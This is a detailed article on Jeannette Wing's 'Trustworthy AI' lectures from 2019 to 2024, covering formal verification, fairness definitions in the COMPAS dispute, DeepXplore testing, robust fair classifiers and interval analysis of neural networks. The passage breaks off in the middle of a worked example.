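# Jeannette Wing's public lectures and talks on trustworthy AI, 2019–2024

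## Background and the first version of the talk, 2018–2019

Since September 2019, Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has given a lecture called "Trustworthy AI" at universities, companies, research conferences and the US Naval Academy. She asks which properties people should want in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and how far anyone can prove mathematically that a system has them. The lecture draws on her long career in formal methods and her later job running a data science institute. Formal methods are mathematical languages and tools for stating what a system should do and proving that it does.

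Wing joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and twice headed its computer science department. Her official Columbia University biography highlights her work on linearizability (a correctness condition for data that several processes use at once) and on attack graphs, which lay out the ways an intruder could break into a system. She was a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research from 2013 to 2017. She came to Columbia in 2017 as director of its Data Science Institute and became executive vice president for research in 2021.

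### Formal verification

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking the output. Formal verification means proving that the program has some property in every case the proof covers, or finding a counterexample, where the property fails. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020), an essay that followed the first talk by a few months, uses the example of a concurrent program, in which several processes run at the same time, that must never deadlock.

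Suppose two processes each move money between the same two accounts, and each account has a lock that only one process can hold at a time. The first process takes lock 1 and then lock 2, while the second takes them in the opposite order. This usually works, but if the first process takes lock 1 and the second takes lock 2 before the first can, each waits forever for the lock the other holds, which is called a deadlock. A tester might run the program a million times without hitting that timing, whereas a model checker, a tool that works through every order in which the steps can happen, will find it and print the sequence. Making both processes take lock 1 first and hold it until they have released lock 2 prevents the deadlock. Whichever process holds lock 1 will then always find lock 2 free, so it can finish its transfer and release both. This short argument proves that no run of the program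 can deadlock.

In the notation of the field the result reads M ⊨ P: the system M satisfies the property P. Here M is the pair of processes and P is "free of deadlock". Often, though, a system depends on something outside itself, and then the assumptions about that environment, E, go into the formula as well:

E, M ⊨ P

If M is the first process alone, nothing in its own code can rule out a deadlock. The proof has to assume that the other process, now part of E, also takes lock 1 first. If that assumption is false, the program may hang even though the proof is valid. Wing's own examples of environments include the operating system around a device driver and the traffic, roads and pedestrians around a self-driving car.

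### "Data for Good" and FATES

In 2019 Wing mostly gave a talk titled "Data for Good". Her curriculum vitae lists eleven university, industry and government talks that year, of which ten had that title and one was about her career. The hosts included IBM, JP Morgan, Google X and the National Security Agency. Of her fifteen conference talks, eight were titled "Data for Good" and one "Trustworthy AI". She gave "Data for Good" at an engineering symposium in Newark two days before the "Trustworthy AI" talk, and at Google X a month after it. So the new lecture began as a one-off for a particular audience.

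The older title is a pun. Wing, in *data for good*, a short post from January 2018, explained that it means using data science for the good of society, on problems such as climate change and health care, and also using data in a good manner. For the second sense she had an acronym, FATES:

- Fairness: models should lead to unbiased decisions or predictions.
- Accountability: someone or something must bear responsibility for a machine's judgment.
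- Transparency: the end user should be able to see how an outcome came about.
- Ethics: this covers the collection and use of data, including privacy, and the ethical decisions that automated systems will make.
- Safety and security: systems should do no harm and should withstand malicious behaviour.

The last letter of FATES stands for two words. In *FATES Elaborated*, a longer Columbia University post, Wing credited the first three letters to a series of workshops on machine learning that had run since 2014, and the E to a group at Microsoft Research in New York. She called the S her "sole contribution". She also doubted that the six properties were complete and said they overlap, since a more transparent system may be easier to make safe.

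Wing was speaking about safety well before she first gave the lecture. On 9 April 2018 she gave a talk titled "Safe Cyber-Physical Systems That You Can Bet Your Life On" at a Columbia event on AI safety, ethics and policy. Cyber-physical systems are those in which software controls something physical, such as a car or a drone. She had already used the title in June 2016, on a panel at a White House-sponsored meeting on safe AI. In the longer FATES post, she described verifying a digital controller in an uncertain physical world as an old problem and verifying systems trained on big data as a new one, an idea she later developed in the lecture.

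The "Data for Good" talks varied in how much of this they covered. In *Data for Good*, a talk at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, Wing (2018) devoted only a handful of some forty slides to responsible use, between a project on bacteria in tumours and another on gang members' tweets. A second version was subtitled "Scary AI and the Dangers of Big Data". Columbia Engineering's *DATA FOR GOOD* (2018), the announcement of one such talk, describes a lecture mainly about FATES, with examples of harmful decisions and fatal errors and of techniques for reducing them. That version is the closer predecessor of "Trustworthy AI".

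### The slides of 25 September 2019

Wing gave the first "Trustworthy AI" talk at Formal Methods at Scale, a one-day workshop. Her title slide gives the location as Washington, but the workshop met in Arlington, Virginia, at the offices of the research institute SRI International. It was one of two workshops held under a US government subcommittee on cyber research. Martin's *Formal Methods at Scale Workshops & Opportunity Motivations* describes their purpose as finding out what helps and what hinders the use of formal methods in real systems. Attendance was by invitation, and the audience worked professionally on proving properties of software. The agenda, CPS-VO's *Formal Methods at Scale*, lists Wing in the last half-hour slot before the closing remarks, under the heading "Looking Ahead", and her role was to tell the audience where their methods might go next.

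Wing (2019) began *Trustworthy AI* with the familiar subject of trustworthy computing, an older research programme on systems that people can rely on. Her slide listed its four properties as reliability, security, privacy and usability. For AI, she widened the first to "Reliability/Safety" and added five more. She took fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics from FATES. The fifth, robustness, was new and meant how little a model's output changes when its input changes slightly.

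At the bottom of the slide, she summarized this as a step from "FAT(E)" to "FASTER". She did not spell out the letters, but they fit fairness, accountability, safety and security, transparency, ethics and robustness. FASTER adds three letters to the workshops' FAT, but only the R to her own FATES. Safety also became slightly less distinct. In 2018 she had defined it as doing no harm, but now it shared a line with reliability and a single question, whether the system does the right thing.

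### DeepXplore

Her first technical example was *DeepXplore*, which she had shown in Rio on the same slides. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) set out to test neural networks systematically, which meant solving two problems. Three of the four authors were at Columbia.

The first was to know how much of a network a set of tests has exercised. Software engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, but this is nearly useless for a network, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers. In most of the systems Pei and colleagues tried, one randomly picked input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold.

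The second problem was recognising a wrong answer without paying people to label every test. They solved it by running several networks built for the same task and looking for disagreement. If two networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one is probably wrong.

The search for such inputs starts from an image x that all the networks put in the same class, c. The program picks one network, j, at random and then alters the image so as to increase

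Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

The first term is the other networks' confidence in class c, the second is network j's confidence in it, and the third is the output of some neuron n that no test has yet activated. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Because a neural network is a differentiable function, the program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjust the pixels accordingly, and repeat until network j classifies the image differently from the others. Constraints keep the image realistic. In the lighting tests, for example, every pixel must change by the same amount, so the scene only gets brighter or darker. The example on Wing's slide came from a lighting test in which a driving network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

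The team tested the method on fifteen networks and five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. It found thousands of errors, and for each network it took less than a second on average to find one on a laptop. The generated inputs reached about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%.

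Wing's slide made this sound somewhat more dramatic than it was. She wrote of thousands of "fatal errors"; Pei and colleagues wrote of "incorrect corner case behaviors", a category that takes in misread digits, and their driving networks were steering through recorded frames. She also described networks of hundreds of thousands of neurons, when all fifteen together had 132,057. None of this touches the method, which proved influential. *RobOT*, a later paper on the same problem, *RobOT* (2021), describes DeepXplore as the first testing work for deep networks and neuron coverage or its variants as the basis of most testing since. But it is testing. A mistake that all the networks share produces no disagreement, and a search that finds nothing proves nothing. In the terms of the formula, DeepXplore supplies counterexamples to P and never a proof of it. (A second system on the slides, PixelDP,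 does offer a guarantee, though only against small changes to the input.)

### What E, M and P become

Wing first showed M ⊨ P as her audience used it and remarked that E is often left implicit. She then adapted the formula to AI by changing the meaning of every symbol. M became a machine-learned model. P became a statement about probabilities, and the tools for establishing ⊨ also had to reason about probabilities. E became the random process or distribution that generates the inputs on which M has to work.

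She then suggested that the audience think of E as the data used to build M. The slide conflates the data a model was trained on with the data it will later be used on. The two may differ, and a proof about the first may not hold for the second. Within months she had replaced E with a separate symbol for data, D.

The first difficulty she listed is that M and P differ in structure and meaning from a program and a property of its behaviour. Another is that modelling E may take as much work as building M. Properties such as fairness and robustness are also ambiguous or depend on chance, unlike "never deadlocks". Because everything is statistical, she expected more from methods that work over continuous quantities than from exact solvers. Her example of a continuous method was interval analysis, which takes a range for each input (this pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.5) and computes a range that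 must contain the output. Her example of an exact solver was a SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula.

She drew from this a list of what the field would need, including new specification languages, new proof techniques and a way to use a failed verification to repair E, M or P. She ended the list by asking whether users can better trust a model that has passed a check, why, and what remains to be done. She offered no answers on the slide.

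"Safety" also appears among these formulas, but in a different sense. In verification, a safety property holds if some bad event never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good event eventually happens. Freedom from deadlock is therefore a safety property, whether or not a deadlock would hurt anyone.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

Wing used COMPAS as an example of an ambiguous P. COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe that gives US courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, which in practice means being arrested again. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin and three colleagues, found that the tool made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but of different kinds. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as risky, while white defendants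 more often got a low score and then reoffended.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly changes the rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. But it distorts other figures, such as ProPublica's statement that 61% of those judged likely to reoffend did so, which is probably too high.

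Northpointe argued in its defence that a given score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right because they were using different definitions of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) made these definitions precise in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Here, f denotes the score, as a probability, and Y = 1 for a person who reoffends.

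- Calibration, Northpointe's condition: among people with the same score, the same share reoffend in every group, and that share matches the score. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | f = v, group) = v for every score v and each group.
- Equalized odds, ProPublica's condition: people with the same true outcome get the same treatment on average, whatever their group. Those who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do those who do not. Kleinberg and colleagues call these two halves balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class.

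Calibration compares how often people with the same score reoffend in each group, while equalized odds compares the scores given to people with the same outcome. An invented example with two groups of 100 people illustrates how much these criteria can differ. Everyone receives either a high score (60%) or a low score (20%), and people in both groups reoffend at exactly those rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
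|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 75 (45 reoffend, 30 do not) | 25 (15 reoffend, 10 do not) |
| Low scorers | 25 (5 reoffend, 20 do not) | 75 (15 reoffend, 60 do not) |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated. A high score means a 60% risk in either group. Yet people in group A who will never reoffend are about four times as likely to be marked high-risk as such people in group B. ProPublica objected to this kind of disparity, which arises here without any error in the score.

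Wing's slide states the equalized odds condition correctly but gets calibration wrong. For calibration, she wrote that the average score of whites who reoffend equals the fraction of whites who reoffend, and likewise for blacks. A perfectly calibrated score can fail this test. In group A, those who reoffend have an average score of 56% (45 people at 60% and 5 at 20%), but the fraction who reoffend is 50%. Without the first "who reoffend", her statement would be true, since the whole group's average score is 50%, but calibration requires more than that. She also labelled Northpointe's condition "statistical parity", which normally means that the two groups have the same average score. Here the averages are 50% for group A and 30% for group B.

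Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy both sides in only two situations. The first is equal base rates, where the same fraction of each group reoffends. Giving everyone that fraction as their score then meets all the conditions, though a judge learns nothing about any individual from it. The second is perfect prediction, where the available facts determine with certainty who will reoffend.

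A few lines of algebra show why. Let b be the fraction of a group that reoffends, p the average score of its reoffenders and n the average score of the rest. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must equal b, so

b = b·p + (1 − b)·n, which rearranges to n = (1 − p) · b/(1 − b)

Equalized odds requires p and n to be the same in both groups. But if b differs between the groups, so does b/(1 − b), and the same p and n can satisfy the equation for both only when p = 1 and n = 0. Every reoffender then has a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero, which is perfect prediction. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because a score can come close to meeting them all only in a population that is close to one of the two exceptions. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge's estimates.

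Wing states the theorem in one sentence on her slide: a score can be equally predictive or equally wrong for all races, but never both. She omits the two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. These matter to her argument because they concern the people being scored and how much the data reveal about them, which belong to E. Where neither exception holds, as in most courts, no choice of M will satisfy both versions of P, so anyone verifying the model must first decide which kind of fairness to prove. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one, and Wing also left the choice open.

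## The lecture takes its lasting form, 2020–2021

Five weeks after the Arlington workshop, Wing opened a three-day symposium on trustworthy AI at Columbia. By February 2020 she had turned her slides into an essay, and in October 2021 she published a revised version in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. The essay fixed the form of the lecture, and Wing's slides for a keynote in April 2022 still follow it almost question by question. One of those slides cites a December 2020 paper as "to appear", so she probably made the slide for her 2020 talks.

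The symposium took place from 30 October to 1 November 2019, according to its programme, Columbia University Data Science Institute's *Trustworthy AI Symposium* (2019). Wing's essay, dated 14 February 2020, mistakenly gives the year as 2020, an error she corrected in the 2021 version. Attendance was by invitation, and the bank Capital One sponsored the event. The programme lists 47 participants from fields that included formal methods, security, fairness and machine learning. Wing reports that they identified eight research challenges. Only two clearly belong to formal methods, namely specifying and verifying systems, and building them to be correct from the start. The others include new kinds of attack, auditing, removing bias from data, and how machines influence human behaviour.

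Wing still gave "Trustworthy AI" less often than her other lecture, "Data for Good". Her curriculum vitae lists four talks called "Trustworthy AI" in 2020 and six in 2021, compared with nine called "Data for Good" in each year. But the audience for "Trustworthy AI" had widened beyond specialists in proof. In 2020 she spoke at Johns Hopkins University's Institute for Assured Autonomy and at a University of California, Santa Barbara summit on AI and COVID-19. In 2021 she spoke at MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems, and at the investment firm D.E. Shaw. Her abstract for the Santa Barbara talk repeats most of the symposium's description word for word and adds that the talk will "pose a new research agenda, from a formal methods perspective".

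### Four promises and four failures

Wing begins with what AI can already do, such as recognising speech and beating the best Go players. She then predicts that AI will drive cars, help doctors diagnose disease, help judges decide more consistently and help employers hire. She gives one example of failure for each of these four uses.

- Driving: graffiti on a stop sign can make an image classifier report that it is not a stop sign.
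- Medicine: noise added to a picture of a benign skin lesion can make a classifier call it malignant.
- Courts: risk scores have shown bias against black defendants.
- Hiring: recruiting tools have shown bias against women. Wing writes of tools in the plural, but her source is a single Reuters story from 2018 about one that Amazon had scrapped.

The stop sign and the skin lesion are examples of robustness failures in which someone altered the input. Fairness failures, such as those of the court scores and the recruiting tool, can occur in ordinary use. Wing states as fact that the court scores are biased, although by her own account a few paragraphs later, whether they are can depend on which definition of fairness one picks.

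### The list of properties

Wing uses the same list in both versions of the essay: six properties from trustworthy computing, seven more for AI, and "others, yet to be identified".

| Property | Wing's question, abridged | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the system do the right thing? | Trustworthy computing |
| Safety | Does it do no harm? | Trustworthy computing |
| Security | How vulnerable is it to attack? | Trustworthy computing |
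| Privacy | Does it protect a person's identity and data? | Trustworthy computing |
| Availability | Is it up when needed? | Trustworthy computing |
| Usability | Can a human use it easily? | Trustworthy computing |
| Accuracy | How well does it do on unseen data? | Added for AI |
| Robustness | How sensitive is the outcome to a change in the input? | Added for AI |
| Fairness | Are the outcomes unbiased? | Added for AI |
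| Accountability | Who or what is responsible for the outcome? | Added for AI |
| Transparency | Can an outside observer see how the outcome came about? | Added for AI |
| Interpretability/explainability | Can a person understand the justification for the outcome? | Added for AI |
| Ethics | Were the data collected ethically, and will the outcome be used ethically? | Added for AI |

Wing again lists safety separately from reliability, but she now counts it among the properties inherited from older systems, and her detailed examples are about robustness and fairness.

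She admits that no system can have every property on the list at once. Machine learning researchers treat accuracy as the gold standard, but people might accept a less accurate model if it is fairer. Some properties also have several reasonable definitions that conflict, as the two sides of the COMPAS dispute found. In 2021 she called the whole list "unwieldy" and hoped that researchers would find a common logic for the properties, as they had for the safety and liveness properties of concurrent programs.

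### From E to D

The old formula E, M ⊨ P still makes sense if M is a whole self-driving car, but Wing is more interested in the learned model inside the car, such as the network that interprets the camera images. If M is that network, P changes, and E has to change too.

Wing describes a learned model as "inherently probabilistic" and writes that the labels on a network's edges are probabilities, which is not quite right. The labels are ordinary numbers called weights, and a small network on her 2022 slides has weights of 5 and −1. Once trained, such a network normally gives the same output for the same input. Chance comes mostly from outside the network, because nobody can say in advance which images the camera will record. Her conclusion still holds, because a claim such as "the model is wrong on fewer than one image in a thousand" is neither true nor false until someone specifies where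 the images come from.

M is also machine-made. A programmer wrote the two-lock program in a few readable steps, so a person can follow those steps to prove that it never deadlocks. Wing compares a deep network to a mass of if-then-else statements that no human would write. Training may not produce the same network twice.

P changes because the new properties involve real numbers. A run of a program either deadlocks or does not. Robustness, by contrast, is a statement about every image within some distance of a given one, and fairness compares averages across groups. Differential privacy, another of her examples, limits how much one person's record can affect what a program reveals. For every possible set of outputs S, it requires

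Pr(output in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε · Pr(output in S, without it)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including somebody's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. To prove such statements, Wing suggests starting from the logics used for cyber-physical systems, which can already express probabilities and mix continuous change with sudden switches, as when a room cools gradually and a thermostat turns on the heating.

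The network never meets the traffic itself, only data about it. So Wing replaces the environment with a description of the data:

D, M ⊨ P

Wing divides data into available data, which developers use to train and test the model, and unseen data, which the model will have to handle later. The 2019 slides had treated the two as one. The distinction matters because developers can inspect the available data but have to rely on assumptions to describe the unseen data. It also raises questions that did not arise in ordinary verification. For example, more training data generally makes a model more accurate, but Wing does not know whether it also makes the model fairer or more robust.

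### What a proof ranges over

When M is a learned model, Wing proposes that a proof cover a class of data distributions instead of "every input" or "every run". A distribution specifies how often each kind of input occurs.

An invented hiring tool illustrates the choice. It invites every applicant who holds a certain certificate. This year 40 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, hold it, so the tool invites both groups at the same rate. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires this. Next year 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B hold the certificate, so the same tool invites the two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart. A proof of fairness for this year's distribution was valid but does not apply to next year's.

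A proof of fairness for every possible distribution would be too much to ask. It would have to cover a year in which everyone in group A has the certificate and nobody in group B does, and only a tool that treats all applicants alike would pass. Wing therefore wants a proof for the given dataset and for all unseen datasets that are "similar" to it, with a formal definition of similar. Her own example is also a recruiting tool, which should be fair to future applicants as well as to those in its training data.

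Robustness has the same difficulty. A classifier that can give more than one answer cannot be robust at every possible image, because a tiny change to an image on the boundary between two answers will alter the result. The usual claim is only that, for a given image, no change below a fixed size alters the answer. Wing is more interested in covering meaningful changes, such as rotating a picture or darkening it, as in the road scene from DeepXplore.

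Which changes a model should respond to depends on its task. Wing points out that a model that looks for cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that checks new cars in a factory should notice it.

### Can anyone trust the description of the data?

Wing herself raises the most serious objection to her formula. Describing unseen data requires assumptions, and if these are the same ones used to build the model, the proof will only repeat the developers' mistakes. She compares this to ordinary verification, which also assumes that E and P are correct. The comparison is only partly fair, because an engineer who doubts the assumption about the other process in the two-lock program can usually read its code, while nobody can yet check an assumption about next year's job applicants.

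One of her two replies is to check D by a different method from the one used to build M. She suggests statistical tools such as predictive checking, in which analysts generate artificial data from D and see whether they resemble real data. This makes the argument less circular, because fresh data can expose a bad assumption even if the model's developers shared it. But it works only for data that somebody already has, and only if the analyst compares the right quantities. In the hiring example, 80 of 200 applicants hold the certificate in both years and the groups stay the same size, so a check of those totals would miss that the tool had become unfair.

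Her other reply is to start with a description small enough to check by hand and improve it step by step. The model for this is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique for verifying large programs. The verifier replaces the program with a simplified version that allows everything the real program can do and some things it cannot. If the simplified version is free of errors, so is the program. If an error turns up, the verifier checks whether the real program can produce it. If not, it adds just enough detail to exclude that false alarm and tries again.

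The technique relies on two things that a description of data may lack. First, the simplified program includes every behaviour of the real one, whereas a small description of future applicants may well leave some of them out. Second, a counterexample can be checked against the real program, whereas for data someone has to judge whether such a year could ever happen. Refinement can therefore correct the mistakes people notice without showing that none remain. Starting from a deliberately broad description would be safer, since a proof for a broad class covers everything inside it, but P may then be impossible to prove, or true only of useless models.

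### A classifier built to stay fair

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) tried to make fairness hold over a class of distributions. Wing was one of the five authors, all at Columbia. In their opening example, an existing method applied to the COMPAS data produced a classifier with a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02. They then reweighted the defendants, as if some kinds of people had become more common and others less. The distribution of each characteristic on its own barely changed, but the gap rose to at least 0.2.

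Their class of distributions consists of all such reweightings of the training sample. Suppose person i has weight wᵢ, and hᵢ is 1 if the classifier accepts that person and 0 if not. For groups A and B the gap is

gap(w) = | Σ_A wᵢhᵢ / Σ_A wᵢ − Σ_B wᵢhᵢ / Σ_B wᵢ |

which is the difference between the two weighted acceptance rates. They look for the classifier with the smallest worst-case error among those whose gap stays below a chosen limit under every weighting.

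The method is a game between a learner, which chooses classifiers, and an adversary, which chooses weights. In each round the adversary shifts weight towards the people the current classifier gets wrong, and the learner must reply with a classifier that is accurate under the new weights and fair under all weights. To find one, it plays a second game within the round, in which the adversary looks for the weighting with the largest gap and adds a penalty for it, and the learner retrains to reduce its errors and the accumulated penalties together. To find that weighting, the program tries a grid of total weights for each group. Once the totals are fixed, the gap is linear in the individual weights, so standard software can find the maximum. The final classifier is a mixture of those from all the rounds.

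Mandal and colleagues tested it on four datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Prediction | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,020 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High rate of violent crime | Majority-white and other communities |
| Law School | 1,823 | Passing the bar exam | White and non-white students |
| COMPAS | 2,000 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |

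They compared it with three existing methods for making classifiers fair and with an ordinary classifier that had no fairness constraint. As they let the weights in the test data move further from equal, the new classifier's unfairness grew more slowly than the others' on most of the datasets, for both demographic parity and equalized odds. This gain in fairness came with a drop in accuracy of at most 5–10% on the original, unweighted test data. The result quantifies the trade-off that Wing had described in general terms.

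The paper also contains a proof, but it does not cover the classifiers in the experiments because it requires 36n/ε² rounds of the inner game, where n is the number of training examples and ε sets the permitted unfairness. For COMPAS, with 1,280 training examples and ε = 0.1, that is about 4.6 million rounds. The experiments used five rounds for demographic parity and ten for equalized odds. Fewer rounds may well be enough, but the evidence for that is the test results.

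The class of distributions in the proof is also too broad to be useful. It allows a weighting that puts all of group A's weight on one accepted person and all of group B's on one rejected person, which makes the gap 1. Only a classifier that gives everyone nearly the same chance of acceptance can keep the gap small under every weighting, and such a classifier predicts almost nothing. In the tests, Mandal and colleagues used a more sensible class, in which each person's weight stays within a set fraction of its original value and the groups keep their sizes. This class still excludes any kind of person missing from the sample, and Mandal and colleagues left wider classes to future work. By 2022 other researchers had done enough work on the problem to warrant a review, *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022).

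The method makes P a condition of training rather than verifying a finished model. Wing's essay calls this approach "correct-by-construction". *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) applies the same idea to individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly.

### What formal methods leave out

Wing concedes that some of her properties, such as transparency and ethics, may never have a formal definition, and that verification can cover only what people can formalize. In the 2021 version she adds that laws and social norms might provide a context in which people can state a narrower question precisely. For example, nobody can write "ethical use of data" as a formula, but a law might require a company to delete records after thirty days, and a verifier could check whether a program meets that requirement.

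The 2021 version also surveys existing tools. FairSquare verifies fairness, LightDP verifies differential privacy, and ReluVal and Neurify use interval analysis to check the robustness of neural networks. Wing notes that each tool deals with only one property and that none of the techniques yet scales easily to industrial systems. It was also an open question how a proof about one component, such as the camera's network, carries over to the whole system, such as the car.

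In both versions she calls formal methods one approach among many. By 2021 she was naming the others: testing, simulation, monitoring systems while they run, analysing threats and vulnerabilities, and reviewing data as carefully as programmers review code.

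## Audiences, worked examples and interviews, 2022–2023

In 2022 "Trustworthy AI" replaced "Data for Good" as Wing's usual lecture. In the university and conference sections of her curriculum vitae, she lists ten "Trustworthy AI" talks for that year and one called "Data for Good". For 2023 she lists four "Trustworthy AI" talks and no "Data for Good" talks in those sections, plus a "Trustworthy AI" lecture for the Global Alliance of Science and Arts under another heading. All eight conference talks were online, and four had hosts in Shanghai, Beijing, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

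Few of these audiences worked on proof, though the one at the Formal Methods 2023 conference in Lübeck did. Wing spoke to two medical audiences at Columbia, the Precision Medicine Initiative in February 2022 and Tissue Talks in May 2023. In November 2022 she addressed the Bell Labs Fellows Conference at Murray Hill, New Jersey. She had worked at Bell Labs as a student in the late 1970s. In March 2023 she gave the keynote at Fordham University's Research Day.

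The announcements suggest that Wing changed her talk little from one host to the next. CCAT's *Distinguished Lecture Series with Jeannette Wing, Ph.D* (2022) announced a talk at the University of Michigan's Center for Connected and Automated Transportation. Its abstract differs by only a word or two from the one in the US Naval Academy's *41st Annual Michelson Memorial Lecture* (2022), and Wing used it again in April for HotSoS, a conference on the science of security. The abstract lists eight fields in which AI decisions affect people, from self-driving cars to housing, but nothing in it is specific to transport or the navy. The only visible adjustment for the Michigan audience was an offer of continuing-education credit.

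The abstract raises the question of whether people can trust AI decisions to be "correct, reliable, fair, and safe", but the properties to be added to the older list are fairness, robustness and accuracy under uncertainty. In 2022, then, safety was still one of several concerns rather than a separate research goal.

### A listener at the Naval Academy

Wing gave the Michelson Lecture in Annapolis on the evening of 22 March 2022, less than a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. One member of the audience published an account of it: Edward Timperlake (2022), in *The 2022 Naval Academy Michelson Lecture*. He belongs to the Academy's class of 1969, which sponsors the series. (He dates the lecture to 16 March, but the Academy and Wing's curriculum vitae agree on the 22nd.)

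Timperlake wrote that Wing presented her research as an open-ended "work in progress" and challenged the midshipmen to continue it. He also reported that she set the problem in the context of the navy's need to win battles, which is the only sign that she adapted the talk for Annapolis. Most of his article concerns Russian weapons, patrol aircraft and the careers of naval officers. He repeats the announcement's phrase about correct, reliable, fair and safe decisions but does not mention the formula D, M ⊨ P.

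He also quotes her as telling the audience that "Computer science is not computer programming". That line comes from her 2006 essay "Computational Thinking", so she may have repeated it in the lecture or he may have added it from the essay.

Timperlake judges information in combat by whether it is accurate, timely and useful. Of these, only accuracy appears explicitly on Wing's list, although availability is close to timeliness. Combat also makes her problem of unseen data harder. Next year's job applicants may differ from this year's by chance, but an enemy who knows which data a proof covers has good reason to produce data it doesn't cover.

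### Linköping

Columbia Engineering's *Prof. Jeannette M. Wing to Receive Honorary Degree from Linköping University* (2020) announced the degree just as the university was postponing the ceremony. Wing travelled to Sweden two years later and gave a talk titled "Data for Good" at a symposium for honorary doctors on 20 May 2022.

Her topic the day before is less clear. Her curriculum vitae lists "Computational Thinking" at Linköping's computer science department, but the Swedish research network ELLIIT announced a talk at 10.15 that morning with an abstract that clearly belongs to "Trustworthy AI". She may have given both talks or changed the subject of one. The absence of the ELLIIT lecture from her curriculum vitae doesn't rule it out, because a podcast interview and a panel from the same year are also missing.

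ELLIIT's abstract is shorter than the usual one. It lists three fields of use instead of eight, adds interpretability to the new properties, and omits the phrase about decisions being correct, reliable, fair and safe.

### Interval analysis at HotSoS

Wing's slides for HotSoS, on 6 April 2022, include a small example of interval analysis that can be checked by hand. A network looks at two pixels, p and q, and decides whether it sees an apple or an orange. Pixel p may have any value from 4 to 6, and q any value from 1 to 5. The network first computes

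a = 2p + 3q and b = −p + 5q

It then passes each number through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Call the results a⁺ and b⁺. The scores are

apple = a⁺ − b⁺ and orange = −2a⁺ + b⁺

and the higher score wins. The property P is that "apple" wins for every permitted pair of pixel values.

Plain interval analysis works out the range of each number in turn. Here a runs from 11 to 27 and b from −1 to 21, so b⁺ runs from 0 to 21. The apple score then lies between 11 − 21 = −10 and 27 − 0 = 27, and the orange score between −54 and −1. These ranges overlap, so they prove nothing. They are also much too wide, because an apple score of −10 would need the same image to have both q = 1, which minimizes a, and q = 5, which maximizes b.

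Symbolic intervals avoid this mistake by keeping p and q in the formulas until the end. Since a is always positive, a⁺ is simply 2p + 3q. The sign of b can vary, so the verifier encloses b⁺ between two straight lines:

(21/22) · b ≤ b⁺ ≤ (21/22) · (b + 1)

The upper line passes through the correct values at both ends of the range, 0 when b is −1 and 21 when b is 21. The lower line is parallel to it and passes through zero. The lowest possible apple score comes from subtracting the highest possible b⁺:

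apple ≥ 2p + 3q − (21/22)(−p + 5q + 1) ≈ 2.95p − 1.77q − 0.95

This is smallest at p = 4 and q = 5, where it equals 2. The other limits follow in the same way.

| | Apple score | Orange score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | −10 to 27 | −54 to −1 |
| Symbolic intervals | 2 to 15.95 | −35.86 to −20.09 |
| True range | 2 to 15.6 | −35 to −21 |

The lowest apple score is now well above the highest orange score, which proves P for every permitted image. Wing rounded 21/22 to 0.95, which put the lowest apple score at 2.1, slightly above the true minimum of 2. The rounding makes no difference here, but a real verifier has to round outwards, because it can "prove" something false if its range misses even one possible score.

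Here D is the set of permitted pixel values, so nobody has to guess what future images will look like. But the result covers only images close to one picture, and it shows that the network gives them all the same answer without showing that the answer is right. If the picture shows an orange and the network labels it as something else, the network is wrong about every image in the range.

Wing's slide does not name a paper for the method, but ReluVal and Neurify use the same technique. Suman Jana and Junfeng Yang's group at Columbia developed both tools, which Wing included in her 2021 essay. From 2019 to 2022, Wing, Jana and Yang shared a JP Morgan grant for the safety analysis of neural networks.

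She describes the method as over 200 times faster than the best approaches that use SMT solvers. SMT solvers extend SAT solvers to arithmetic and treat each ReLU exactly, as a choice between two cases. The figure is probably ReluVal's average speedup over Reluplex, an SMT-based verifier. It compares running times, so it does not mean the method can handle a network 200 times larger.

### Splitting the problem

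If the ranges still overlap, either P is false or the ranges are too wide, and the verifier cannot tell which. It can then split the problem into easier parts. In the fruit example it would treat positive and negative b separately:

- If b is at least 0, then b⁺ = b. The apple score is 3p − 2q, which is at least 2, and the orange score is −5p − q, which is at most −21.
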